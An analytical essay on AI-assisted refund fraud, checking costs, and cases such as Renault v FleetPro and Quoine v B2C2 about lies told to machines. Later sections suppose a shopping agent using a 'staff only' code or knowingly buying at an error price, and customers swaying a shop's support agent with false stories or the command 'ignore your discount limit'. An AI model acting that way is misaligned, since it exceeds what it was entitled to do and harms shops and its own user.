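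Estimates of a retailer's losses depend heavily on the assumed fraud rate. Home of Direct Commerce's *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* includes an example from another returns company, ReBound. If a fashion retailer sells £100 million of goods a year, customers return a fifth of them, and one return in 20 is fraudulent, the retailer loses £1 million. It would lose £1.8 million at the federation's rate of 9 per cent and £400,000 at Appriss's 2 per cent.

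Refund fraud may not be growing as fast as the headlines suggest. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 merchants in 37 countries, and 61 per cent said refund and policy abuse had risen. Yet the share of merchants reporting each type of online fraud fell for the second year running. Both can be true if the merchants who still suffer refund abuse suffer more of it. But the survey included more European and Latin American merchants than the year before, which may explain part of the change. The most common form of refund abuse was claiming that a parcel never arrived, which doesn't require a picture.

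None of these estimates measures how much AI agents add to the fraud. In the surveys, retailers report whether returns were fraudulent, but they rarely know what software the customer used. The estimates may also not capture faked damage photos properly. The federation's ranking of fraud types includes empty boxes, swapped items and altered labels, but has no category for customers who report damage and keep the goods. Some retailers may not record such a refund as a return.

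Forter's figures are about AI, but they are hard to use because they come without a starting level, so the number of cases could still be very small. In December 2025, Gülen cited Forter as saying that AI-doctored refund claims had risen by more than 15 per cent since the start of the year. In May 2026, Forter reported a 15 per cent rise in all returns abuse over six months and attributed it to AI images.

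### When does a check pay for itself?

A provider that wants to minimise its losses should check a claim when

share of claims that are false × detection rate × value of the refund > cost of the check

A false damage claim costs the retailer the full refund, because the customer already has the goods. Suppose a shop can spend $3 to check a $40 claim and catches 70 per cent of false ones. If 9 per cent of claims are false, each check saves an average of 0.09 × 0.7 × $40 = $2.52, so the shop loses 48 cents per check. If 14 per cent are false, each check saves an average of $3.92, and the shop gains 92 cents. Checking breaks even when about 10.7 per cent of claims are false.

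So a shop would check every one of these claims if it relied on Appriss's figure, but pay them all unchecked if it relied on the federation's. With Appriss's 2 per cent for outright fraud, the check would save only 56 cents. All three figures cover returns of every kind, not damage claims specifically, so none is the right one to use. The shop would do better to ask for the goods back in a few hundred randomly chosen cases and count how many arrive intact or not at all.

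The rule also leaves out the business lost when checks annoy honest customers. Suppose one in 50 honest customers who are checked decides to shop elsewhere, and each would have brought in $50 of future profit. Each check on an honest customer then costs an extra dollar on average. When 14 per cent of claims are false, 86 per cent of checks fall on honest customers, so the average check costs 86 cents more and the savings drop from 92 cents to 6 cents. If one in 30 leaves, checking loses money.

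Merchants who check everyone should expect to lose some good customers, though how many is uncertain. The National Retail Federation found that 57 per cent of shoppers had at some point stopped buying from a retailer that charged them for a return, but a fee is different from a request for a video.

Retailers can check only the claims that look risky. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, suggests letting software decide ordinary small claims and having a human review claims that involve large orders, new accounts or frequent claimants. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 claims for $40 each, and 90 are false. Checking them all costs $3,000 and prevents $2,520 in false refunds. But if 60 of the false claims come from 200 accounts that are new or claim often, checking only those 200 costs $600 and prevents $1,680 in false refunds. The other 800 customers get their money straight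 away, and the shop accepts that it will pay the 30 false claims among them.

As with refund limits, the shop should still check a random sample of the rest, or it won't notice when fraudsters switch to making small claims from older accounts.

### Getting the goods back

For durable goods, the best evidence is the item itself, because an image generator can fake damage only in a picture. But if a return costs $12 and catches 95 per cent of false claims, requiring one for a $40 item pays for itself only if nearly a third of claims are false. Bogg has a reasonable compromise. Its bags are bulky and expensive to ship, so it often lets customers keep a defective one, but it asks for the bag back if the defect looks suspicious.

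The shop also has to open the parcel before it pays the refund. In one established scam, people alter return labels so that an empty box appears to have arrived near the retailer's warehouse, then demand a refund because the tracking shows "delivered". A courier's scan, like a photograph, is therefore unreliable evidence for a refund.

To avoid paying for returns, some Chinese sellers ask the buyer to cut up the item and film or photograph it, so that the buyer can't keep something usable. Buyers can use AI to fake this evidence too. The clothing seller's suspicious photo was supposed to show a garment the buyer had cut up. In another case Li describes, a buyer who had worn a pair of cheap shoes for days sent what looked like an AI-generated clip of the damage, and took the shoes apart only when the seller insisted.

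### Live video

Boll & Branch asked the customer who had reported torn sheets to show the damage on a video call, and the customer never replied. A Chinese buyer who had complained about a broken mug withdrew the claim when the seller asked for a video. Both cases suggest that a simple request for video can stop people who expected an easy refund.

The call needs to be live, since the crab buyer was able to send recorded videos. An employee can ask the customer to turn the item over, hold it next to the delivery label or press on the crack, and a customer using a prepared clip couldn't follow those requests. In December 2025, Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, recommended in China Daily that sellers ask for longer videos with several specified actions, because AI struggled to combine people and objects smoothly. AI may soon get better at this.

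Some honest customers will also abandon their claims, because they don't want to show their home to a stranger or don't think $20 is worth a call. A shop that counts every abandoned claim as fraud will therefore overestimate how well its calls work. It can reduce the problem by letting customers choose between a call and returning the item.

### Where the image came from

Image provenance is a record of how a picture was made and edited. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI products to put visible and hidden markers in the images they generate. A marker gives the shop good grounds for refusing the claim. But users can remove the markers or choose a foreign tool that doesn't add them, so a missing marker proves very little. Platforms also often compress pictures when customers upload them, which can destroy the original data.

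Platforms could at least keep the original photo file. They could also have customers take the photo in the shop's app, which would make it harder to submit an edited image, although someone could still photograph one on a screen.

Without a marker, a shop can use software that estimates whether a picture is fake. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have launched such tools. A detector gave the mug photo a 92 per cent probability of being artificial, but such a score isn't the probability that the customer is lying. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of genuine photos. If 9 per cent of all the photos are fake, about 64 per cent of the flagged ones are fake. If only 2 per cent are fake, that figure falls to 27 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of the customers whose photos are flagged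 are honest. A flag is therefore a poor reason to refuse a refund, though it is a good reason to ask for a video call or a return.

In the federation's survey, 85 per cent of retailers used AI or machine learning against return fraud of all kinds, but only 45 per cent found it effective.

### Sharing claim histories

A retailer can learn much more about a customer from seeing ten refund requests to ten shops in a month than from seeing one. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wants retailers to build databases of repeat offenders and share them with each other, because she believes that a small share of fraudsters cause most of the cases. Automated fraud is most vulnerable to somebody connecting the claims, and a shared history makes that more likely.

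Like purchase limits, it works best when it tracks delivery addresses or payment cards rather than account names. It works less well against refund services whose customers use their own accounts, at least until those customers have made several claims.

Shops should compare a customer's claims with their purchases instead of just counting the claims. Someone with three damage claims in 200 orders is probably unlucky, and also a very good customer. Appriss Retail says the top 1 per cent of customers generate up to half of a retailer's sales and run into fixed limits more often because they buy more. Its solution is to warn customers before refusing them, which it says can cut abusive returns by 90 per cent. But many of those returns are legitimate by its own definition, so the figure doesn't show that a warning would stop someone who fakes photographs.

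Mistakes are more serious in a shared database than in one retailer's own records. If one retailer wrongly suspects a customer, she can normally shop elsewhere or dispute the payment with her bank. If every retailer sees the same entry, she may have trouble getting a refund anywhere, and she may never find out why. Retailers that share histories should therefore record the evidence, tell the customer, and delete the entry if her claim turns out to be true.

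## Renault v FleetPro: discount codes and lies told to a computer

The crab buyer's fake video had to convince a seller, but when someone types a student code into a checkout page, software applies the discount and no person has to believe the customer is a student. In 2007 the High Court in London had to decide whether someone can deceive a company by lying to its computer. The case concerned 214 cars that a broker had bought at a discount meant for airline pilots.

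### A discount for pilots

FleetPro Technical Services ran a scheme with Renault UK that let members of the British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) and their immediate families buy new Renaults at a discount. According to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, FleetPro ordered 217 cars through the scheme in ten months, but only three of the orders came from people entitled to the discount. BusinessCar's *Judge slams Renault duo* reports that the other orders came through Broker2Broker, a website run by FleetPro's sole director, Russell Thoms, which passed the discount on to other brokers, who resold the cars to the public.

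Thoms emailed each order to a sales executive at Renault UK and included either the word "BALPA" or the number 46172, which marked it as a pilot's order. The executive printed the email and an assistant typed the order into the computer. Everything after that was automatic, as SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007) notes. The system ordered the car from Renault in France and recorded that the discount applied.

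Renault UK sued FleetPro and Thoms for almost £700,000, or about £3,270 for each of the 214 cars. The case was not a criminal prosecution but a civil claim for deceit, which lets the victim of a deliberate lie seek compensation.

### The last human brain

Judge Richard Seymour called the assistant "the last human brain in contact with the claim" that an order qualified for the discount. But Renault struggled to identify anyone the orders had fooled. The judge found that two of Renault's fleet sales employees either knew perfectly well how FleetPro was selling so many cars or had chosen not to find out. By comparison, a similar scheme for Microsoft had produced five sales in three years.

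That left Renault's computer as the possible recipient of the misrepresentation. Seymour saw no objection in principle to holding that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to "a machine acting on behalf of the claimant", provided the machine was set up to process the false information differently from true information. Renault's computer met this condition because it gave the discount to orders marked as a pilot's but not to ordinary orders.

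This test depends on what the computer would have done with correct information, which an engineer can usually find out, rather than on what the computer believes. The law also treats the company, rather than the machine, as the person deceived. Renault UK received the false statement through its computer, much as it might have received one by post.

FleetPro and Thoms also argued that Renault UK's own decision to process the orders broke the chain of causation between the false statement and the sale. Seymour rejected this, following a 1914 ruling that a liar is still liable even if the victim's agent knew the truth. The rule seems right, since otherwise a fraudster could avoid liability by having an accomplice inside the company. Thoms was personally liable, even though he acted for FleetPro, because he had made the false statements himself.

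### Why Renault still lost

Renault proved the deceit but lost the case. It had made a profit on every car, and most if not all of them were built to order. The judge reasoned that those cars would never have been built without the false orders, so the orders had left Renault UK better off.

Tettenborn (2007), a law professor, explains in the short note *Deceit* that Renault had not shown it would otherwise have persuaded the same customers to pay the standard price. The court also had no power to make FleetPro hand over its profit, because FleetPro did not owe Renault the special loyalty that, for example, a trustee owes. FleetPro therefore kept the money, a result SCL calls rather harsh because Renault certainly missed out on its full profit.

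The lamp shop has the same problem with a misused code. It makes $25 on a lamp sold at the full price of $60, and $13 if a returning customer uses the new-customer code and pays $48. If she would have paid full price, the code cost the shop $12, but if she would have gone elsewhere, it earned the shop $13. The shop is therefore worse off overall only if more than 52 per cent of such customers would have paid $60. It could estimate that share by withdrawing the code from a random half of its visitors for a month and comparing sales, which would be better evidence than Renault had.

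The motor-trade columnist Rupert Saunders also attributes the lack of damages partly to the two employees who turned a blind eye. He is probably wrong, because the judge had decided that the employees' knowledge was no defence. Renault might not have minded losing, since its fleet boss told Saunders the company had wanted to prove FleetPro fraudulent and deter other brokers.

Renault could have stopped the orders more cheaply by asking for a membership number with each one and checking it with the union. Even an alert when one scheme sold many times more cars than expected would have worked, if it had gone to someone other than the two employees.

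### Can a machine be deceived?

English criminal law had struggled for years with lies told to a computer, partly because the Theft Act 1968 used the word "deception". Before then, the offence was obtaining property by a "false pretence", which drew attention to what the offender did. The Act changed the term to draw attention to the effect on the victim's mind.

That caused problems when victims had no reason to think about the matter. A shop assistant who accepts a stolen credit card may not care whether the customer is entitled to use it, because the card issuer will pay the shop anyway. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the assistant was still deceived if she would have refused the card had she known the truth. *Fraud* (2002), by the Law Commission, which recommends changes to English law, notes that many people found this reasoning artificial. A prosecution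 could also fail if the assistant admitted that she would have taken the card anyway.

The Commission thought machines were an even harder case. A machine "has no mind", so it cannot believe anything and cannot be deceived. Someone who got goods by giving a machine false information would normally be guilty of theft, but someone who got a service that way might have committed no offence. In one of the Commission's examples, which resembles the misuse of a student discount code, a person gives false identification details to download data reserved for people who have paid to belong to some category.

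The Commission had itself proposed extending the meaning of "deception" to cover machines. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 already did something similar, by treating a machine's response to a forged document as if a person had accepted the document as genuine. After reading the responses to its proposal, the Commission decided that this was too artificial and would cause difficulties in ordinary cases with human victims. It concluded that the real wrong was taking a valuable benefit without paying, and recommended a separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly, which became section 11 of the Fraud Act.

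I find it hard to fit a discount code into that account.

A customer who pays $48 for a $60 lamp has paid most of the price, and she has bought goods rather than a service. The main thing wrong with her purchase is that she falsely claimed to be a new customer.

Parliament went further than the Commission had thought necessary. Section 2(5) of the *Fraud Act 2006*, the rule on statements to machines, covers any system or device "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications". The Act's explanatory notes give the sensible reason that a special rule for modern technology would be artificial, because a false letter that nobody opens raises the same difficulty as a false entry that only software processes.

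The Act also moved the focus back to the offender, so nobody has to believe the lie. Prosecutors' guidance on the *Fraud Act 2006* gives the example of someone who enters false card details on a supermarket's website to get groceries. Renault's difficulty over loss would matter much less in a prosecution, because intention is enough. The Act also defines loss to include not getting what one might get, such as the full price of a car.

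Prosecutors must still prove dishonesty. Since a Court of Appeal decision in 2020, a jury first decides what the defendant actually knew or believed, then judges the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. The defendant need not have realised that others would call it dishonest. The maximum sentence is ten years, but a prosecution over one $12 discount is unlikely. The guidance warns against using the criminal law to protect companies' commercial interests.

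### Belief without awareness

The civil law of deceit still refers to belief. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda and some other places, set out the elements in *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd (Appellant) v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 6 others* (2025). A person commits deceit by making a false representation without believing it, intending someone else to believe it, and causing that person to believe it. The claimant, a former prime minister of Georgia, had put about $750 million into two life insurance policies on the advice of a banker who was dealing fraudulently with his money.

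The banker had never said "I will not steal from you", and his client had not consciously thought about it. Several English judges had held that a victim must be aware of the representation, but the Privy Council disagreed. Quinn Emanuel's *A new dawn for banking misrepresentation claims under English law* describes the Privy Council's example of a passenger who hails a cab without meaning to pay. The passenger has deceived the driver, who assumes he will be paid even if he never consciously thinks about it.

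According to Foot Anstey's *The Privy Council Decision on “Conscious Awareness” in Fraudulent Misrepresentation Claims*, *Renault v FleetPro* was one of the cases that helped the judges reach this conclusion. If a victim had to be aware of a representation to sue over it, a company could never sue over a lie told only to its computer. The judges had to reject either the awareness requirement or cases like Renault's, and they rejected the requirement.

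This gives Seymour's ruling more weight than it had in 2007, when SCL described it as not strictly a precedent. The Privy Council's decision does not bind English courts, but they usually take its views seriously. (The deceit claim itself failed because it was too late under Georgian law.)

Quinn Emanuel advises that a company suing over a lie told to its machine must still show how the machine would have acted on the correct information. For an ordinary checkout program, one test order may be enough.

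### What entering a code represents

Entering a discount code is always a request for a discount. It may also be a statement about the customer, depending on what the shop would naturally take it to mean. *Deceit in the UKPC* (Hoyle, 2025), a barrister's note on the Privy Council's decision, explains that a defendant is responsible for an assumption the claimant would naturally make in response to the defendant's words or actions, but not for one the claimant made independently.

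Here is how that might apply to four codes for the $60 lamp.

| Code | What entering it implies | Is it false? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code, 5% off, printed on the shop's home page | Nothing beyond a request for the discount | No | None needed |
| First-order code, 20% off, used from a second account | That the customer has not bought from the shop before | Yes, if the offer made the condition clear | Compare delivery addresses and payment cards as well as accounts |
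| Student code, 25% off | That the customer is a student | Yes, if she is not | Verify student status, then issue a code that works only on that account |
| Leaked staff code, 40% off | That the customer works for the shop or has its permission | Yes, if she knows what the code is for | Apply the discount to staff accounts and abolish the code |

If the shop intends the 5 per cent code for new customers but advertises it to everybody without saying so, a returning customer who uses it has not misled anyone, because the shop assumed on its own that the customer was new.

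The wording of the first-order code matters too. A second account literally meets the terms of "20 per cent off for new accounts", which makes using one closer to a policy gap, but it does not meet the terms of "20 per cent off your first order". A customer who invents a name for the second account is in a worse position still, because she has actively hidden who she is. The Privy Council drew a similar line between a seller who conceals a defect and one who merely keeps quiet about it.

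The case against a customer who misuses a student code depends largely on how the shop releases the code. If she had to tick a box confirming that she is a student, she made an express statement, and there is little to dispute. If a friend passed her the code without explanation, she may not know that it has a condition.

The leaked staff code is closest to Renault's case. The number 46172 would mean nothing to a stranger, but Thoms knew it marked an order as a pilot's. A person can therefore make a false statement by entering a string of random characters if she knows what it stands for. Someone who finds the same string labelled "40% off lamps" on a coupon website doesn't know this, although such a large discount might make her suspicious.

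Some codes are false through no fault of the customer. When the British shop's chatbot made up an 80 per cent discount code, the customer would not have misrepresented anything about himself by typing it into the checkout, because he would only have been repeating what the shop's own program had given him.

A claimant cannot turn every disappointed expectation into an implied statement. Hoyle expects the Privy Council's decision to encourage more creative claims of this kind, but notes that in two earlier cases the judges found that the defendants had made no representation. A customer who combines two public codes because the checkout allows it and no rule forbids it would have a good defence that they made no representation either.

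### An agent that tries every code

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the lamp as cheaply as possible, and the agent finds all four codes online. The public code gives a price of $57, the first-order code $48, the student code $45 and the staff code $36. An agent that tries them all and keeps the lowest total will choose the staff code. This is likely to happen often, because shops tend to reserve their largest discounts for the smallest groups. An agent can do this without any inclination to cheat if it is told to minimise the price but isn't told to check who qualifies.

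The user could argue that an agent trying a code is asking whether it works, rather than making a statement. That is a fair description of trying an unlabelled code that may have expired. It is much less convincing if the agent found the code under the heading "staff only", because the checkout can verify that a code is valid but relies on the agent for whether the user is entitled to it.

Knowledge is the harder problem, because the agent read the heading but the user may have seen only the final price. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a July 2026 statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts. No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf. According to the taskforce, a user could be liable for deceit over a chatbot's false statement only if the user intended the false output or was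 reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. The question of whose state of mind counts when an agent makes the statement is also behind California's AB 316.

If the confirmation email lists a "staff discount" and the user lets the shop send the lamp anyway, she can no longer say she didn't know. Under the prosecutors' guidance, a person may commit fraud by failing to correct a false impression if the original representation is a continuing one. It is arguable whether an order counts as continuing until delivery, but cancelling it would be safer.

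Developers can avoid most of this by having the agent store each code with its conditions, ask the user "Are you a student?" before using a student code, and discard any code whose conditions it cannot establish. The user spends a few seconds answering and sometimes misses a discount she wasn't owed.

Shops should not depend on developers doing so, particularly as an agent can also guess codes. Limiting wrong entries helps, but an agent can get round a per-account limit by using several accounts. Tying a code to one account is more reliable, because the code won't work for anyone else who guesses it.

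### Germany, Australia and China

Germany's computer fraud offence, section 263a, covers using data without authority and other unauthorised interference with the processing, as well as using incorrect data. A leaked staff code is genuine, so a prosecutor would probably rely on unauthorised use rather than incorrect data.

German courts read that phrase narrowly. In a 2001 decision on cash cards, the Federal Court of Justice asked whether the same conduct towards a human would have been deception. For a staff code, a court would imagine a shop clerk in place of the checkout and ask what the clerk would have understood. Seymour's test depends instead on how the actual machine would have handled the truth. The German offence also requires damage to someone's assets, so Renault's difficulty over loss could arise there too.

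In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), the High Court of Australia upheld a man's conviction for larceny, the old name for theft. He had closed his bank account but kept the card, and used it to take $200 from a cash machine that was offline and would pay anyone with a card and the right number. He argued that the bank had consented because it had programmed the machine to pay. The court held that a machine could not consent for the bank, and that the bank had not agreed to pay people who had no account.

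That reasoning works well for banknotes but badly for discounts, because a customer who underpays for a lamp has not obviously taken anything without the shop's consent. Australia's federal Criminal Code has since defined deception to include causing a computer to make a response that the person is not authorised to cause. This is wider than the English rule because it doesn't require a false statement. It could cover a customer who dishonestly makes a checkout combine two codes against the shop's published rules.

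Chinese courts have applied both theft and fraud law to such cases. In 2006 a cash machine in Guangzhou deducted one yuan from Xu Ting's account for every 1,000 he withdrew, and he took about 170,000 yuan more than he had. A court sentenced him to life in prison for theft, then reduced the sentence to five years after a public outcry.

But a Shanghai court later convicted five students of fraud for getting free meals from KFC, whose ordering system still accepted vouchers for which they had already claimed refunds. The student who discovered the fault and taught it to others was sentenced to two and a half years. The fraud convictions imply that a customer can deceive a company through its software, since Chinese fraud law, like German law, traditionally requires the victim to be mistaken. Some Chinese scholars object that a machine cannot be mistaken and would call such cases theft.

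The students presented vouchers they knew had no value left, which is easy to describe as a lie. A shopper who collects an overly generous coupon in her own name and within the platform's terms tells no such lie, so it is misleading to call both cases "coupon loopholes".

### When the recipient weighs reasons

A checkout program compares a code with a list, but a shop's AI support agent may read a customer's explanation and decide whether to grant the discount. It might write "the customer is a student, so she qualifies" before granting it, which looks more like a belief than anything Renault's computer did. An English criminal court doesn't need to decide whether it is one, because a language model is plainly a system designed to respond to communications. A customer who dishonestly lies to it for a discount commits the same offence as one who lies to a clerk.

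A civil claim is harder, because the shop must show what the agent would have done if it had been told the truth. Unlike the checkout, a language model may not give the same answer every time. Enyo Law reports that the taskforce acknowledges in its statement that a court may be unable to establish what would have happened, because a model's reasoning is often opaque and may not be recoverable afterwards.

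Unlike with a human clerk, a shop can rerun an AI agent's conversation with the lie replaced by the truth, provided it has kept the conversation, the instructions and the exact version of the model. Suppose the agent grants the discount in 70 of 100 runs with the lie and in 40 of 100 with the truth. If the lie never makes the agent refuse a discount it would otherwise have granted, it accounts for 30 of the 70 discounts, or 43 per cent. Civil courts require proof that something is more likely than not, so these figures alone would not show that the lie caused the discount. For that, the lie would have to more than double the rate at which the agent grants it.

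This worry is realistic, because customers in the simulated airline tests by Nakash and colleagues still succeeded in nearly half of their attempts without a planned false story. Those customers did withhold facts and persist, so they probably succeeded more often than customers who volunteer the truth would. A court might also decline to decide the question on numbers alone. But a shop whose agent often gives discounts to people who admit they don't qualify will struggle to blame its losses on customers who lied.

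An agent may also doubt a customer's story and pay anyway. In the English case *Hayward v Zurich* (2016), an insurer suspected that a man was exaggerating a back injury but settled his claim because it feared that a judge would believe him. When the exaggeration came to light, the Supreme Court let the insurer undo the settlement, although it had never fully believed him. By analogy, a support agent's written doubts about a customer's story should not excuse the customer, provided that the story still influenced the result.

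A customer can sway a language model without saying anything false, for example by asking it to make an exception or telling it a true but irrelevant story about a bad week. A customer who gets a discount this way has persuaded the shop's agent rather than deceived it, even if a clerk would have refused. Pretending to be the shop's manager is different, because the customer is making a false claim about who wrote the message.

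A bare command such as "ignore your discount limit" falls between the two. It is neither true nor false, so it is hard to treat as a false representation under English law unless it implies that the customer has authority to give it. Germany's computer fraud offence might cover it as unauthorised interference with the processing, but a court that asked whether the same words would have deceived a human clerk might conclude that they would not.

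Shops can make these cases easier to decide by having their AI agent ask customers whether they qualify for a discount. When a checkout simply accepts a student code, a court has to work out what the customer implied by entering it. An agent can ask "Are you currently a student, and where?" and store the reply. A program should then check the answer against the university's records, and the discount should depend on that check rather than on whether the customer persuaded the agent.

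## Taking a wrong price: Quoine v B2C2 and the Mango Markets prosecution

Someone who buys a $60 lamp that a shop has mistakenly listed at $6 makes no false claim, unlike someone who enters a leaked staff code, who may in effect be claiming to work for the shop. So a shop that wants to undo the lamp sale has to rely on what the buyer knew about the price, or on something she did to bring it about. In Quoine v B2C2, a cryptocurrency case, a Singapore court considered what a buyer or seller "knows" when programs do the trading. The Mango Markets prosecution, in the United States, concerns a trader who moved the price himself.

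### From a password change to a price 250 times too high

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) cites an estimate that Quoine did about 98 per cent of the market-making there. One of Quoine's programs set the prices of these offers using prices from other exchanges.

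On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program. The program could no longer receive outside prices, so it stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off. Customers gradually used up the existing offers, and by 19 April very few were left.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. To check whether they could repay it, the exchange continually calculated what the ether would cost at the prices then on offer. With so few offers left, their security no longer covered the loans by this calculation, so the software automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price. Pulsar's orders used up the cheapest offers first, then more expensive ones, until they reached those of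 B2C2, another market-maker.

B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed it, knew it would stop working without offers to read, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the usual rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the usual rate, it would have received about 12.4. The exchange didn't check whether the borrowers could pay. Pulsar, one of the borrowers, had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's software sold roughly 3,000 on its behalf.

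A rule that blocked any trade at more than, say, twice the last price would have prevented these trades. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms said that filled orders were irreversible. Quoine pointed to a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that this statement was not part of the contract. Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

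### When a mistake undoes a sale

Contract law mostly holds people to what they appear to have agreed to. If a shop could cancel a sale whenever it had privately meant a different price, customers could not rely on a purchase. The law makes an exception, called unilateral mistake, when one side is mistaken and the other knows it or, in some circumstances, should have known. Singapore has two versions of this rule.

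Under the common law, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, if the seller was mistaken about a term, such as the price, and the buyer actually knew this. A buyer who deliberately ignores an obvious mistake is treated as knowing about it, and a court can infer what a buyer knew partly from what a reasonable person in the same position would have realised.

The other version comes from equity, a more flexible set of rules that courts developed alongside the common law. It covers a buyer who should have known of the mistake, even if they didn't, but only if they also behaved unconscionably, for instance by sharp practice. The contract is then voidable, meaning it stands until the mistaken party cancels it. A court can refuse to cancel it if that would harm someone who has since bought the goods in good faith.

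The leading retail case in Singapore is *Digilandmall*. In 2003 an online shop listed a laser printer at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, some after looking up the usual price. The contracts were void. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal, the decision rested on findings that each buyer actually knew about the error.

The common-law rule doesn't cover mistakes about the surrounding facts. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The judges said that a seller may keep quiet about such a misunderstanding, unless he knows the buyer thinks the seller is promising old oats. A shop that types $6 instead of $60 is mistaken about a term. But a shop that deliberately charges $6 because it wrongly believes a valuable lamp is a cheap copy is mistaken only about the lamp, and a collector who knows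 it is genuine can buy it without saying so and keep it.

### The programmer's knowledge

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, around midnight. The trial judge therefore asked what Boonen had known when he wrote the software. Four of the five appeal judges broadly agreed, but WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out that they also counted knowledge gained later, up to the moment when the programs made the contract. A trader who learns of a fault on the exchange and leaves the program running to profit from it therefore can't rely on having written it innocently.

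The majority's test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake.

Boonen did neither. He had first set the fallback price much higher, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in a very unusual market. He thought it unlikely that anyone would accept the price, and he hadn't considered borrowers whose positions the exchange would close automatically. The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

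The majority also doubted that there had been any mistake about the price, since both sides' programs had done what they were programmed to do. The borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances, like the trainer's mistake about the oats. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, and the court left the amount of damages for later.

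The majority had a good reason for this result, since both sides had chosen to let programs trade without a human looking at each contract, and neither had bargained for a right to review the trades afterwards. But the test favours programmers who give less thought to what their code might do. If Boonen had noted in the code that only a malfunction could trigger the fallback price, and that B2C2 would then make a huge profit, B2C2 might have lost, even though its software would have behaved identically.

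### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and using them does not mean accepting whatever they do in every circumstance. His test was what any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. The answer was easy here because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

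Mance accepted that the common-law rule did not fit and relied on equity instead. He objected that the majority's test demanded too much, since Boonen would have had to know in advance that every possible trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. He also thought Quoine's carelessness should not decide the case, because the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

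The majority called this approach "wholly artificial" because it involves imagining a human inspection that the parties had agreed to do without. It could also make traders unsure which deals are final. Nobody would knowingly buy at 250 times the market rate, but a price 30 per cent away from the market could result from an error or from a bad day in the market. Mance addressed this by limiting his test to gross errors with no other plausible explanation. His view seems better for those cases, because B2C2 would have lost only a windfall.

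Even then, a reversal can hurt the party that gained. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin it had gained. Nobody argued in court that this should prevent the reversal, but it shows how quickly programs can pass on the proceeds of an error.

### An agent that notices the error

B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. This mattered to the majority because it makes sense to ask what the programmer knew if the program can do only what he told it to. The developer of a language-model agent, by contrast, doesn't write a rule about lamps, and the agent may respond differently to the same page on two occasions. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own, but did not have to decide how.

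Suppose a user asks an agent to find a lamp for less than $50. The agent finds one at $6, notices that the same lamp costs $60 in every other colour, writes "This is probably a pricing error" in its reasoning, and buys it. The developer does not know about the lamp, and the user has not seen the price. The table below applies the two approaches from *Quoine* to this purchase, although the majority wrote its rule only for deterministic programs.

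| Who realised before the purchase that $6 was an error? | Majority's rule | Lord Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The sale stands | The shop can cancel if any reasonable buyer would have seen the error |
| Only the agent | The sale probably stands, unless the court treats the agent's knowledge as the user's | Same test |
| The user, because the agent asked her first | The sale is void | The shop can cancel |
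| Only the agent, but the user had told it to look for pricing errors | The sale is probably void | Same test, with a weak position for the user |

The second row leads to an odd result under the majority's rule, because a customer whose agent spots the error keeps the lamp, while a customer who spots it herself loses it. This would come close to exempting everyone who uses an algorithm from the law of mistake, which the majority wanted to avoid.

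If a court instead treated the user as knowing whatever the agent wrote down, developers would have a reason to build agents that don't write down their suspicions. Mance's test avoids this because it depends mainly on the price and the circumstances. Its weakness is that $6 is less clearly wrong than 250 times the market rate, since shops sometimes take 90 per cent off to clear old stock. The agent's reasoning would then be useful evidence of how the price looked to a buyer at the time.

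A developer can make such cases simpler by having the agent ask the user before it buys anything far below the usual price. The user then decides whether to go ahead, knowing that the price is probably an error. The agent could also ask the shop whether $6 is correct. If an employee says yes, the shop will struggle to claim later that it was mistaken. A chatbot's confirmation is weaker evidence, because the chatbot may be reading the price from the same faulty catalogue.

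Agents also give shops less time to notice a pricing error. The lamp costs the shop $35 including postage, so each sale at $6 loses $29. If the error lasts an hour, fifty shoppers who happen to see it would cost the shop $1,450, whereas 5,000 agents watching for price drops would cost it $145,000. The shop can prevent most of this loss by holding any order priced below cost for review, except in planned clearance sales.

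### Order terms and error fares

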